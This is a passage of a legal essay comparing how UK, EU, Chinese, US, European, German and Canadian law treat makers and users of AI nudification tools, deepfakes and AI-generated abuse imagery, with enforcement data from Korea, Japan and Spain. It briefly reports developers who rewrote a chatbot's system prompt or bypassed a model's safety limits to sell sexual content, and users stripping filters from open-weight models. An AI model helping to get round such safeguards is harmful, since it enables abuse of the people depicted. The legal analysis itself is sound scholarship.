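Most people who run nudification sites would also be guilty under section 3A's test, since their server logs and the complaints they receive would show what they believed. The two tests give different results for a programmer who puts a one-click undressing tool online and never checks what people do with it. He can say he gave the matter no thought, which is a good answer to a charge that requires belief but not to one under section 66I.

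The stronger argument for treating the two kinds of tool differently is that defenders need attack programs. A security consultant uses the same password cracker as a criminal, so a jury can infer little about its owner. An undressing tool has far fewer honest uses, so its appearance is better evidence of what it is for. This argument does not hold for general image models, which have at least as many honest uses as a password cracker. Whether the law covers them depends on whether a reasonable person would see them as nude generators.

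### The EU ban

The EU uses fines to enforce its ban on certain AI systems, which the AI Act has prohibited since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Article 5(1)(ba), reproduced in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), bans "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of any system that makes or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The ban applies unless the person has given consent that is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Point (bb) bans systems that do the same for child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

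Read literally, that would ban any image model that can be prompted to draw a nude, but the regulation narrows the ban, as ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* explains. Providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, are in breach if such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Deployers, who use a system in their work, are in breach if they use it to make such material.

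So a provider can be liable through purpose or through something very like negligence. The word "reproducible" should protect a provider whose system produced one picture that nobody can get it to make again. The lack of safeguards is part of the prohibition itself, unlike the English defence, so a regulator would normally have to show it. The law firm Paul Weiss's guide, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, lists the safeguards that the regulation's recitals suggest, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and checking prompts and outputs.

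The ban covers providers outside the EU who put systems on the EU market. It does not cover Anna making a fake at home, because the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal reasons. Any punishment for her would come from national criminal law.

Before the text was final, *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), by the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, urged legislators to cover only systems without adequate safeguards and not to endanger open-source development. Legislators accepted the first request, but the AI Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to the prohibitions in Article 5. However, the ban applies to AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from the models inside them. A developer who publishes only a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may therefore fall outside the ban. The Commission's guidelines could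 settle this. Consultation on a draft runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Four tools

| Tool | Section 46A, once in force | Section 66I | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained to make abuse images of one child | Maker guilty; holder and supplier guilty unless they prove a defence | Does not apply to images of children | Supplier probably in breach |
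| Nudification app | Applies only if made for images of children | Maker and supplier guilty; user not | Provider in breach |
| General image model with filters | Does not apply | Probably not guilty | Provider in breach only if the filters are inadequate |
| Open-weight model whose filters a user removed | User guilty if that was his purpose; developer not | User may be guilty; developer probably not | User in breach if he markets it; developer's position unclear |

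The LoRA is the easiest case to decide, and a nudification app is nearly as easy unless its customers are schoolchildren. The maker may not have built the app for pictures of children, but if he knows that many of the uploaded photographs show pupils in uniform, a court could find that he now adapts and supplies it for that use.

Supplying a general image model with filters is legally safe only while the circumstances stay the same. When X's users discovered in the last days of 2025 that Grok would undress people in images, Grok was not yet a nudification app. But by the time it had posted millions of sexualized images, a reasonable person might have thought that X was supplying one, among other things. Unlike the Budapest Convention, section 66I does not require the forbidden use to be the primary one. Because X supplies Grok as a continuing service, it could become guilty without changing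 the product, if the facts around it changed. Section 66I was not in force then, so courts will not test this on those events.

An operator in that position would have to prove that it took all reasonable steps. It could still take them because it controls the servers. A developer that publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot change the copies afterwards, so it has to take its reasonable steps before release. Keeping nude pictures out of the training data is a stronger precaution than attaching a separate filter that a user can delete in minutes, and a jury could think that a developer who relied on the filter alone had not taken all reasonable steps. The developer needs this defence only if its model looks like a nude generator.

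Removing the filter probably counts as adapting the model. If a man strips out the filter on his own computer, and a reasonable person would think he did so to make nudes, he has committed an offence with a maximum sentence of three years, even if he never generates a picture. If he then makes a fake of his neighbour, he commits a second offence, with a maximum of six months. Someone who makes the same fake with a downloaded copy that a stranger has already stripped commits only the second offence. Ministers said they were not aiming at users, so prosecutors may not charge people who strip the filter for their own use, but the section does not require this.

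Where no tool offence applies, a prosecutor has to use the ordinary rules on helping someone else commit a crime. In England, the Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that a helper must intend to assist or encourage the crime, so a developer who only expects some strangers to misuse a general model is not an accomplice. Germany may be stricter. The University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* reports that a research team led by the computer scientist Steffen Herbold concluded that German prosecutors can charge technology companies that tolerate the use of their systems to make abuse imagery. Tolerating a known risk in this way is close to dolus eventualis.

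### The Alien Chat convictions

Chinese courts have gone further without any tool offence, by treating the developer as the maker of the output. Alien Chat, a companion app launched by a Shanghai company in 2023, used a language model from abroad to let paying members talk to AI characters. Police detained two of the people behind it in April 2024 after users reported sexual conversations. By then the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000).

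Police experts examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classed 3,618 (29%) as obscene. The obscene chats came from 141 of the 150 users, according to the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报) report *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). Because the sample included only paying users, it is weak evidence about the 92,000 people who used the app without paying.

In September 2025 the Xuhui District Court convicted both defendants of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The offence requires a purpose of profit, which the membership fees made easy to prove. The dispute was over whether the defendants intended the obscenity. Under Chinese law, people act intentionally if they know their conduct will cause harm and let it happen, so the court did not have to find that the defendants aimed to produce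 obscene chats.

The court's main evidence was the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user types anything. The defendants had rewritten it repeatedly. Cao (2026) reported in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* that the court found the model would not have kept producing obscene text without those changes, and that the defendants made them to help sexual conversations run more smoothly, not to improve the product. The court also relied on the defendants' inaction. As industry insiders, they knew of the government's 2023 rules on generative AI, but they had made no security assessment, had not registered the app with the authorities and had done nothing to stop pornographic output.

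The omissions show at most that the defendants tolerated obscene chats, and many careless start-ups would look the same. The prompt is much better evidence of intent. It told the model that "explicit sexual content" was to be expected, a line that one defendant's own lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, quoted to a newspaper. Zhou said his client had only wanted the model to be livelier and to meet users' emotional needs, and that foreign models of the time tended to produce pornography anyway, according to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). If that tendency was strong, it weakens the court's finding on causation. It does not help the defendants much on intent, because someone worried that a model will produce pornography does not tell it that explicit content is expected.

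The harder objection is about whether the developers or the users made the pornography. Zhou pointed out that the chats were private and that the users steered them. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that the developers at most helped users make it, and questioned punishing the helpers when nobody had charged the users.

The charge changed at every stage of the case. Police detained the main developer for producing obscene material. Prosecutors approved his arrest for producing and disseminating it, then prosecuted him only for disseminating it, and the trial court convicted him of producing it. On 3 December 2026, in the final ruling on appeal, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit and left both sentences unchanged (刘, 2026, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*). Adding dissemination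 makes the conviction depend less on whether the developers wrote the chats, because a company that delivers text to paying customers distributes it, whoever wrote it.

The Legal Daily (法治日报) report *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes a similar case in which a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, addressed the users' role more fully. Zheng, a former AI programmer at a large games company, and five others had bypassed a model's safety limits and sold access to sexual chats and pictures. They argued that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users acted only inside a framework the six had built, so the six had substantive control over the output and had made it. They received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

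Their intent was much easier to prove than in the Alien Chat case, because Zheng had set out to copy a foreign pornographic chatbot after trying it. That reasoning would not support convicting the developer of a general model with working filters, who has no comparable control over what users generate with it. It would apply to someone who strips the filters from an open-weight model and sells access to it.

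The six had produced more than 370,000 still images and earned $24,000, less than seven cents an image. In China the quantity of obscene material affects the sentence, and the traditional quantities are based on the assumption that someone had to make each item. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in charge of the case, said courts should discount numbers inflated by a system that generates pictures in batches with one click, and should treat private, on-demand generation differently from public distribution.

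## How far do constitutions and human rights allow intent to be dropped?

Parliament can displace Lord Reid's presumption in *Sweet v Parsley* with clear words. But a constitution or human rights treaty binds the legislature itself, so judges applying one can sometimes strike down or rewrite an offence however clearly it is worded.

The constitutional and human rights rulings below limit how far a law can drop intent, but none of them requires a wish to harm. Judges have usually required something less, such as knowledge of the facts or recklessness about them. American courts require this mainly when a law punishes speech, Canadian courts when the sentence can be prison, and German courts whenever the state punishes anyone. The European Court of Human Rights has focused on who must prove what.

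### American speech cases

American legislators can often impose liability without requiring fault, though speech is the main exception. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), the Supreme Court let the government prosecute people for selling narcotics without alleging that they knew what they were selling.

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that made it a crime for a bookshop to stock an obscene book, even if the bookseller did not know what was in it. The Court contrasted this law with strict food laws, which improve what the public eats by leading grocers to check their food. A bookseller who fears prosecution stocks only the books he has had time to read, so the public loses lawful books along with obscene ones. The Court therefore required some knowledge of the contents, without saying how much. Strict liability would similarly push a website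 that hosts downloadable image models to remove every file it could not test.

The same minimum applies to child abuse images. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) allowed states to ban their sale even when they are not obscene, but only with some proof of fault, and *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) accepted recklessness as enough. In *X-Citement Video*, the judges departed from the statute's most natural grammatical reading and applied "knowingly" to the performer's age, partly because they doubted that Congress could punish a distributor who did not know the performer was a minor. They were less worried about people who film performers, who can ask them their age in person, but a user who generates a picture has nobody to ask.

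*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) extended the reasoning to threats. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and a jury convicted him under a test that required only that a reasonable person would have found them threatening. The Supreme Court agreed that the Constitution does not protect threats, but by seven votes to two it required recklessness, meaning that the sender was aware others could take his words as threats of violence and sent them anyway. The majority reasoned that without this requirement, people unsure of where the line lies would hold back lawful speech. It did not require purpose or knowledge, which would have made threats much harder to prosecute.

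The English test for sexual fakes is whether the accused reasonably believed the person shown had consented. *Counterman* rejected this kind of objective standard for threats, but it is unsettled whether American courts would also reject it for fakes. In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a law on real intimate pictures that covers a sender who "should have known" that the person shown did not consent. Bethany Austin had found nude pictures that another woman sent to Austin's fiancé, and she attached copies to a letter about why the engagement ended. The court held that the state did not have to prove a malicious motive, because the motive makes no difference to the harm.

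But that ruling came four years before *Counterman* and relied on the privacy of real pictures, whereas a fake discloses nothing private. A US law that copied the English wording would probably face a serious challenge, and requiring recklessness would be safer. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has a similar weakness, because it does not specify what mental state is required about consent.

### Private possession and the Anderegg case

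Possession offences in the United States face another limit, which doesn't depend on what the accused knew. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film, which police had found in his house. It held that a state may not dictate what a person watches alone at home, although it may ban the sale of obscene films.

In *Osborne*, the Court refused to extend that protection to sexual photographs of real children. It said Ohio was trying to destroy a market that gives people a reason to abuse children, not to control Osborne's thoughts. It added that each photograph is a lasting record of the victim's abuse.

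Neither reason applies when there is no victim. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a 1996 federal ban on images that merely appear to show a minor. The government had pointed out that some defendants could escape conviction by proving that they had used only adults. The Court replied that making a speaker prove his speech lawful raises serious constitutional difficulties, and that a defendant may have no way of finding out who is in a picture he did not make. Section 2252A now allows the defence that no actual minor was used, which puts the same burden on the accused. A person who downloads a realistic image from a stranger may be unable to tell whether it is a photograph or AI-generated.

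Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A, which covers images of imaginary children but generally requires them to be obscene. Anderegg's case did not exactly match any of the precedents. His images were allegedly obscene, unlike the ones the 1996 law reached. The government conceded that they showed no real child, so *Osborne* did not directly apply. Like Stanley, he kept them at home.

The case began in October 2023, when Meta reported an Instagram user who had sent such images to a minor and explained how he made them. Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a minor. In February 2025, the trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession charge and let the other three proceed, The Independent reported. Prosecutors were appealing by March, according to Newser's *Appeal Asks* (2025).

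The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026 in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, with Judge Lee (2026) writing for a unanimous panel of three. The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines, but the judges answered that Stanley's film reels almost certainly had too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material about adults. The judges read it as a ruling about the home that applies whatever the film shows.

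Prosecutors then offered four reasons for an exception, and the Supreme Court had rejected all of them in 2002:

- Abusers could use the images to groom children. The 2002 answer was that a state cannot ban speech because it raises the chance of a crime at some indefinite time.
- The images could make abuse seem normal. The Court had found the link to actual abuse too remote.
- A ban would shrink the market for real abuse images. The Court had thought the opposite more likely, since few people would risk prison for abusing children if a computer image would sell as well.
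- Realistic fakes make it hard to prove that a real image is real. The Court had refused to let the government suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

Better evidence could change the first two answers, because the court said in 2002 that a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to abuse might justify a ban. The government mostly repeated its old arguments, and the judges looked at the research themselves and found it inconclusive. One official study found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possession had also engaged in other aggravating conduct, such as abuse, before or during the offence. The study cannot establish whether the images led to that conduct, and it covers only people who were caught.

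Technology has weakened the fourth answer the most. In 2002 the difficulty of telling real images from fakes was mainly a prediction, but analysts today sometimes recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim. Lee made a related point in a separate opinion, joined by one colleague and reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major training dataset, so AI images might increase the demand for real ones. The government had not raised this, and the record did not contain enough evidence to decide it. PACT, a child-protection group, raises the same objection in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*. The objection is more persuasive for the LoRA files that offenders train on abuse imagery and sell to each other than for a general model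 whose developer scraped such images by accident.

In a separate opinion, Lee invited the Supreme Court to give guidance in a suitable case. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, also thinks the Court needs to clarify the law. The government's ordinary deadline for seeking review passed on 23 November 2026 with no public sign of a petition, although a justice can extend it by up to sixty days. The other three charges against Anderegg remain.

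Even if *Anderegg* stands, it protects very few people, mostly those against whom prosecutors can prove only possession. Someone who downloads an obscene image has received it, and someone who generates one has produced it. Section 1466A punishes both more severely than possession, with a minimum of five years in prison. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit, a neighbouring appeals court, upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime pictures, reasoning that obscenity is unprotected whether the children are real or fictional. In March 2026, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). *Anderegg* also does not address images of recognisable children. The Supreme Court's 2002 ruling did not consider the ban on altered pictures of real children, because nobody in the case had challenged it,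 but the Court remarked that such pictures affect the interests of real children. A LoRA trained on one girl raises the same concern.

### Presumptions of guilt in Europe

Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees that everyone charged with a crime is presumed innocent. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights explained how much freedom this leaves legislators. Amosi Salabiaku had gone to a Paris airport to collect a parcel of food and left with a locked trunk that turned out to contain ten kilograms of cannabis. A French court gave him the benefit of the doubt on the drug charge but convicted him of a customs offence, under a rule that presumed anyone in possession of smuggled goods to be guilty.

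The European Court found no violation. It held that states may in principle punish a bare fact without proof of intent or negligence. They may also use presumptions of guilt, within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. The French judges had looked at the evidence and would have accepted a defence of unavoidable error, so they had not applied the presumption automatically.

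English judges apply this loose test by asking how severe the sentence is, how easily an innocent person could fall within the offence, and how hard it would be for that person to prove the defence. In *Lambert*, the cocaine case, most of the judges thought it disproportionate to make a man who faced a possible life sentence prove that he did not know about the drugs. A jury that thought his story as likely to be true as false would have had to convict him. Those judges used their power under the Human Rights Act 1998 to interpret statutes compatibly with the Convention, and read "prove" as imposing only an evidential burden. Lambert still lost his appeal, because his trial took place before the Act came into force.

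In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the House of Lords decided two cases differently. Sheldrake was drunk in charge of a parked car, and the statute excused him if he proved that he was unlikely to drive. The Lords left that burden on him because he knew his own plans better than anyone and the danger of drunk driving is obvious. The other defendant was accused of belonging to a banned terrorist organisation, an offence that carried up to ten years in prison. To be excused, he had to prove that he joined before the ban and had taken no part since. By three to two, the Lords reduced this to an evidential burden, since an innocent person might have no way to prove it.

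These cases suggest that the two new British tool offences are not equally secure against a human rights challenge. Section 66I, the nudification offence, requires the accused to prove that he took all reasonable steps to prevent abuse. On balance, that burden would probably survive, because he chose to supply the tool, should have records of his precautions, and does not have to prove what was in his mind. In *R v Johnstone* (2003) the Lords accepted a similar burden for traders accused of selling counterfeit goods, where the maximum sentence was ten years. The Court of Appeal had also accepted one for employers, who must prove that they did what was reasonably practicable for safety, although that offence then carried only a fine. The burden in section 66I is harder to justify in some respects, since the offence carries up to three years in prison and the stigma of a sexual offence, and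 it covers a hobbyist who publishes code for free.

In its memorandum, the Home Office defends the missing fault element by citing *R v G* (2008). The defendant, a different G from the prisoner with the explosives manuals, was fifteen and had sex with a twelve-year-old girl who he said had told him she was fifteen. The Lords held that Article 6 governs how the state proves an offence and does not dictate which elements the offence must have. That is a strong answer to the complaint about fault but a weaker one to the complaint about the burden of proof. If the same reasoning applied there, a legislature could avoid the presumption of innocence by turning every element into a defence.

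Section 46A, on abuse-image generators, is closer to *Lambert*. Prosecutors must prove that the accused had the file and that another person made it for creating abuse images. The accused must then prove that he did not know or suspect this. The maximum sentence is five years. A LoRA file is also harder to identify than a picture, and its name may not show what it is for. If someone posts one in David's group chat and his phone saves it, he may have little evidence except his word that he did not know what it was.

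English courts put the full burden of proving the equivalent defence for abuse images on the defendant. That offence also carries a five-year maximum, and a judge might want to treat the two alike. But the judge could instead follow *Lambert*, which would keep the offence in place but require the prosecution to disprove David's ignorance once he pointed to evidence of it, such as a log showing that he never opened the file.

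### The free speech objection to the English deepfake offence

According to a *Sunday Times* report of 26 January 2025, cited by the Society of Conservative Lawyers, the British government had believed that an offence of creating deepfakes would breach Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression, unless it required specific intent. The report said ministers had dropped that requirement. The society welcomed the change, arguing that a fake made out of curiosity does the same damage as any other. Parliament then passed section 66E, which requires no ulterior purpose but allows a defence of reasonable excuse.

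The objection was probably never strong. Article 10 allows restrictions that are necessary to protect the rights of others, and the European Court has accepted convictions of people with good motives. The artist in *Karttunen v Finland* (2011) had downloaded sexual pictures of what appeared to be teenage girls and exhibited them to criticise how easy they were to find on the internet. The Finnish courts accepted that this was her motive but still convicted her, without imposing a penalty. The European Court rejected her complaint.

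An intent requirement can itself breach the Convention. In *Söderman v Sweden* (2013), a man had hidden a camera in a bathroom to film his fourteen-year-old stepdaughter naked. A Swedish court acquitted him of molestation because he had not meant her to find out. The European Court held that Sweden had failed to protect her private life, since neither its criminal nor its civil law gave her a remedy. The same intent requirement would also protect someone who makes a fake and hopes the victim never sees it. The ruling concerned a child and a real recording, so it does not oblige states to criminalise every private fake of an adult.

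Article 10 has most force for satire. An Austrian court had banned the display of a painting that showed public figures in sexual positions, with painted bodies and heads cut from newspaper photographs. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v Austria* (2007), the European Court found a violation by four votes to three, partly because nobody could mistake the scene for reality. Section 66E covers only images that look like photographs or film, so most satire of this kind falls outside it. A satirist who made a realistic fake of a politician would have to prove a reasonable excuse.

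### No punishment without guilt

Germany has the firmest rule against punishment without guilt. Its Federal Constitutional Court derives this principle from human dignity and the rule of law, and since 2009 has treated it as part of the constitutional core that even EU law cannot override. In 2015 the court relied on the principle to stop the extradition to Italy of a man convicted in his absence, because it was not clear that an Italian court would hear the evidence again.

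Guilt in this sense includes negligence, so the German legislature could punish someone who carelessly assumed that a colleague consented, provided the statute expressly covered negligence, as section 15 of the *Criminal Code* requires. But it could not imprison people for having a file they had no reason to know about. A rule that made the accused prove their ignorance would probably fail too, because it would require courts to convict even when they doubted the person's guilt.

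In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that regulators may fine a company under data protection law only for an intentional or negligent breach. If judges read the AI Act the same way, a provider that took every reasonable precaution against nudification should not face a fine.

### Prison and private drawings in Canada

In a 1985 ruling on British Columbia's motor vehicle law, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the state cannot combine imprisonment with absolute liability, the Canadian term for what other countries call strict liability. The law set a minimum of seven days in jail for driving while suspended, even for drivers who did not know of the suspension. The Court reasoned that combining the two would lock up people who have done nothing blameworthy.

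Legislators can avoid the rule by allowing a defence of due diligence, meaning reasonable care. In *R v Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), a case about false advertising with a maximum of five years in prison, a narrow majority allowed the law to make the accused prove they had taken reasonable care. The defence in section 66I works in almost the same way. The Court has been less willing to let the law presume a purpose. In *R v Oakes* (1986) it struck down a rule that anyone caught with drugs had to prove they did not mean to sell them. A Canadian law that presumed an intention to distribute from the possession of one fake would be vulnerable for the same reason.

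In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the offence of possessing child abuse images, which Canadian law defines widely enough to include images of imaginary children. The Court accepted a reasoned fear of harm where the American judges would demand a direct connection, so the arguments that failed in *Anderegg* largely succeeded. But it made exceptions for two kinds of material kept only for private use: written or visual material that the holder created alone, such as a diary or a drawing, and recordings of the holder's own lawful sexual activity.

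*Sharpe* predates image generators, and a user who prompts one may not have created the image "alone", since the user supplies only an idea and a model trained on other people's photographs generates the image. The Court made the exception because it thought punishing private self-expression came close to punishing thoughts, which is a reason to extend it to prompted images. But the Court also thought that such material posed little risk to children, which is less plausible for a realistic image that could be mistaken for a record of abuse. A Canadian court would probably refuse the exception for realistic images and might allow it for cartoons.

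### Which designs would survive

In the table, "Decided" means that a court has ruled on the point. The other entries are inferences from the cases above, and the ones about fakes of adults are the least certain.

| Design | United States | England | Germany | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a sexual fake of an adult, with negligence about consent | Doubtful | Probably valid | Probably valid if the statute says so | Probably valid |
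| Making such a fake and keeping it, with no further purpose | Doubtful | Probably valid | Probably valid | Probably valid |
| Possessing at home an obscene image of a child who does not exist | Decided: invalid in the Seventh Circuit | Probably valid | Probably valid if realistic | Decided: valid, with an exception for private creations |
| Possessing an abuse image, where the accused must prove ignorance | Probably invalid | Probably valid, perhaps with a lighter burden | Probably invalid | Doubtful |
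| Supplying a nudification tool, where the accused must prove reasonable precautions | Doubtful if the tool counts as speech | Probably valid | Doubtful unless the prosecution proves negligence | Probably valid |
| Prison with no fault element and no defence | Decided: invalid for selling books; often valid elsewhere | Decided: not in itself contrary to Article 6 | Decided: invalid | Decided: invalid |

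Courts also differ in what they can do when an offence violates rights. An American or Canadian court can refuse to apply it. An English court can only reinterpret the statute or declare it incompatible with the Convention, which leaves the offence in force until Parliament changes it. British ministers therefore risk less than their American counterparts when they draft an offence close to the limits of what rights allow.

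To survive constitutional and human rights challenges in all four countries, an offence of sharing fakes would probably have to require prosecutors to prove recklessness about consent, and put no more than an evidential burden on the accused for any defence. Australia's federal offence already requires recklessness. English charging figures did not rise when prosecutors no longer had to prove purpose, so this design might prevent few convictions, though nobody has measured how often suspects fail to think about consent at all.

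## Do the broader offences punish too many people?

An offence can be constitutional and still lead to convictions of people who have done little or nothing wrong. Lawyers call the general problem overcriminalization and debated it long before image generators existed, mostly over drugs, guns and terrorism. Their objections apply much better to some of the new AI offences than to others.

### What the critics fear

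Douglas Husak, an American philosopher of law, made the general case against overly broad criminal law in his 2008 book *Overcriminalization*. He objects mainly to how much of ordinary life criminal statutes cover, and less to their number. In a review of the book, Gardner finds it especially striking that people who think of themselves as law-abiding now commit crimes regularly, and stay out of court only because police and prosecutors hold back. Officials can then single people out for other reasons, such as belonging to an unpopular minority.

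Husak also worries that extra charges help prosecutors press people into pleading guilty. In the US, someone who downloads an obscene image of a child could be charged both with receiving it, which carries a five-year minimum sentence, and with possessing it, which has no minimum for a first offence. If prosecutors offer to drop the receiving charge, pleading guilty to possession can look sensible even to someone with a decent defence.

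Dubber (2001) argued in *Policing Possession* that possession replaced vagrancy, the old crime of wandering about without visible means of support, as the offence American police use to sweep up people they consider dangerous. Police can find an illegal item in any search, and finding it provides most of the proof. New York legislators went further and presumed that anyone in the same car or room as illegal drugs knowingly possessed them.

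In 1998 New York police made 106,565 arrests for possession offences of all kinds. Of the people arrested, 33,219 went to prison or jail, but only 295 cases ended in a verdict by a judge or jury, so nearly all of those prisoners must have pleaded guilty. Of the 295 defendants who received a verdict, 129 (44%) were acquitted. They probably had the best defences, so those who pleaded guilty would have won less often at trial, but some of them might have been acquitted.

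Dubber's figures come from a time when officers searched pockets and cars in the street. Seizing and examining a phone takes far longer, so mass sweeps for AI images are less likely. But once police have a phone for any reason, they can look through everything on it, and a possession charge is available if the original suspicion leads to no other charge.

The English criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth is more concerned with principle. *The Diffusion of Criminal Responsibility* (Ashworth, 2017) starts from the principles that people answer for what they do and not for what others do, that informed adults are responsible for their own free choices, and that nobody should be guilty without fault. He argues that many risk-based possession offences satisfy none of these. Such offences punish people for having something that might lead to harm, without proof that they meant it to. An offence of preparing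 for terrorism at least requires an intention to commit terrorism.

England's new offence of possessing an abuse-image generator is open to the criticism that it punishes too many people. Someone with a LoRA file may never have made a picture with it, any harm depends on a later choice, possibly someone else's, and if he claims ignorance he must prove it. The criticism does not apply to the sharing offences, because a person who sends a fake nude to the office has done the harm himself. Ashworth accepts that some new wrongs deserve new crimes, and gives modern slavery and domestic coercion as examples.

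Husak would allow a criminal law only if it directly advances a substantial state interest and goes no further than necessary. Gardner thinks this test is too permissive because Husak does not rule out expressing disapproval as a substantial interest. Gardner would require the law to prevent harm in proportion to the burdens it imposes. Applying either test requires evidence about whom the offences catch and whether the harm declines.

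### Whom the Korean police caught

The most evidence comes from South Korea, which amended its law in October 2024. Police caught 387 suspects in sexual deepfake cases that year up to late September, 80% of them teenagers, according to The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024). In the year from November 2024, The Korea Herald reported, police caught 895 teenagers, 61.8% of the total. The teenage share fell, but the number of teenagers caught roughly doubled, from about 35 a month to about 75.

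Officials attributed the overall rise in online sex-crime suspects to AI tools becoming easier to use and to the amendment broadening what the police could punish. A long police crackdown also contributed. Nobody has published how many of the 895 did something that the old law allowed, such as making a fake and keeping it. That number would be the most useful evidence on whether the amendment went too far.

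English-language reports often call these people "arrested", but most of them are never formally detained. Asia News Network's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* reports 1,438 arrests over the same year and 72 formal detentions, or 5%. The proportion was similar in the next six months, when police caught 1,506 suspects for online sexual offences of all kinds and detained 87.

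Most defendants who reach an ordinary criminal court also avoid prison. A South Korean lawmaker's office reviewed the cases of 87 people indicted for deepfake crimes since 2021. Fewer than a third went to prison, and nearly 60% received suspended sentences, fines or acquittals, according to *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Judges tended to go easier on first offenders and on those who repented. All these cases arose under the narrower law, and they probably include few of the teenagers, because many young suspects go through the juvenile justice system instead.

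These outcomes are much milder than the seven-year maximum suggests. The law may still be too broad, though, because being investigated for a sexual offence is serious for a fourteen-year-old even if no court sentences him.

It is disputed whether the teenagers knew they were doing wrong. Cho Seung-no, who leads a Seoul police cybercrime team, told a forum that many suspects had treated the fakes as entertainment to share among friends and said they had not realised it was a serious offence (Jung 2026, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*). But 백 and 박 cite an Education Ministry survey from late 2024 in which pupils generally understood that such acts are crimes and that victims suffer. The survey came after months of news coverage, and suspects have a reason to plead ignorance, so both accounts could be partly right.

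Another survey they cite is more worrying for anyone who relies on prosecution. In 2023, about 19% of Korean children and teenagers said they had committed a digital sexual offence, and most of those had also been victims. The category is much wider than deepfakes, but if even one in twenty of those who admitted an offence had made a fake, the police have caught a small minority of the people making them. Who gets caught depends mostly on who gets reported, which is close to what Husak describes.

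### School cases in Japan, Spain and England

Japanese police handled 123 cases of AI-generated sexual deepfakes of children in the first half of 2026, up from 60 a year earlier, according to Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026). The victims included 79 junior high school students and 38 high school students. In the first nine months of 2025, about half of the perpetrators were classmates, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Images of Minors Spark Police Action in Japan* (2025).

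In Almendralejo, in south-west Spain, schoolchildren made fake nudes of girls in their town and shared them. In 2024 a youth court found 15 of them responsible for creating child abuse images, among other offences. It gave each a year's probation and ordered them to attend classes on equality and the responsible use of technology. The court could give a mild sentence for such a serious offence because Spain tries minors under separate rules.

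English law can punish a fake nude made as a joke more harshly if it shows a classmate rather than a teacher. A sixteen-year-old who makes a realistic fake nude of his teacher faces the creation offence, which has a six-month maximum. If the picture shows a girl in his class, it falls under the Protection of Children Act 1978, where the maximum for an adult is ten years. The classmate's age also makes consent irrelevant, so two sixteen-year-olds who generate such pictures of each other for fun are both guilty.

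Hodge Jones & Allen, a law firm that defends people accused of such offences, warns that someone who thinks "it's just a joke" may still be breaking the law. It expects the first cases to test how far the law should apply to conduct that is merely careless or misunderstood.

### Do the laws deter?

In June 2026, Korean police said that deepfake offences had fallen compared with the same period a year earlier, and credited tougher law and their own crackdown with convincing people that punishment was certain (장, 2026, *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*). But the earlier period began in November 2024, near the height of the public alarm, when unusually many victims were coming forward, so some decline was likely even without the tougher law.

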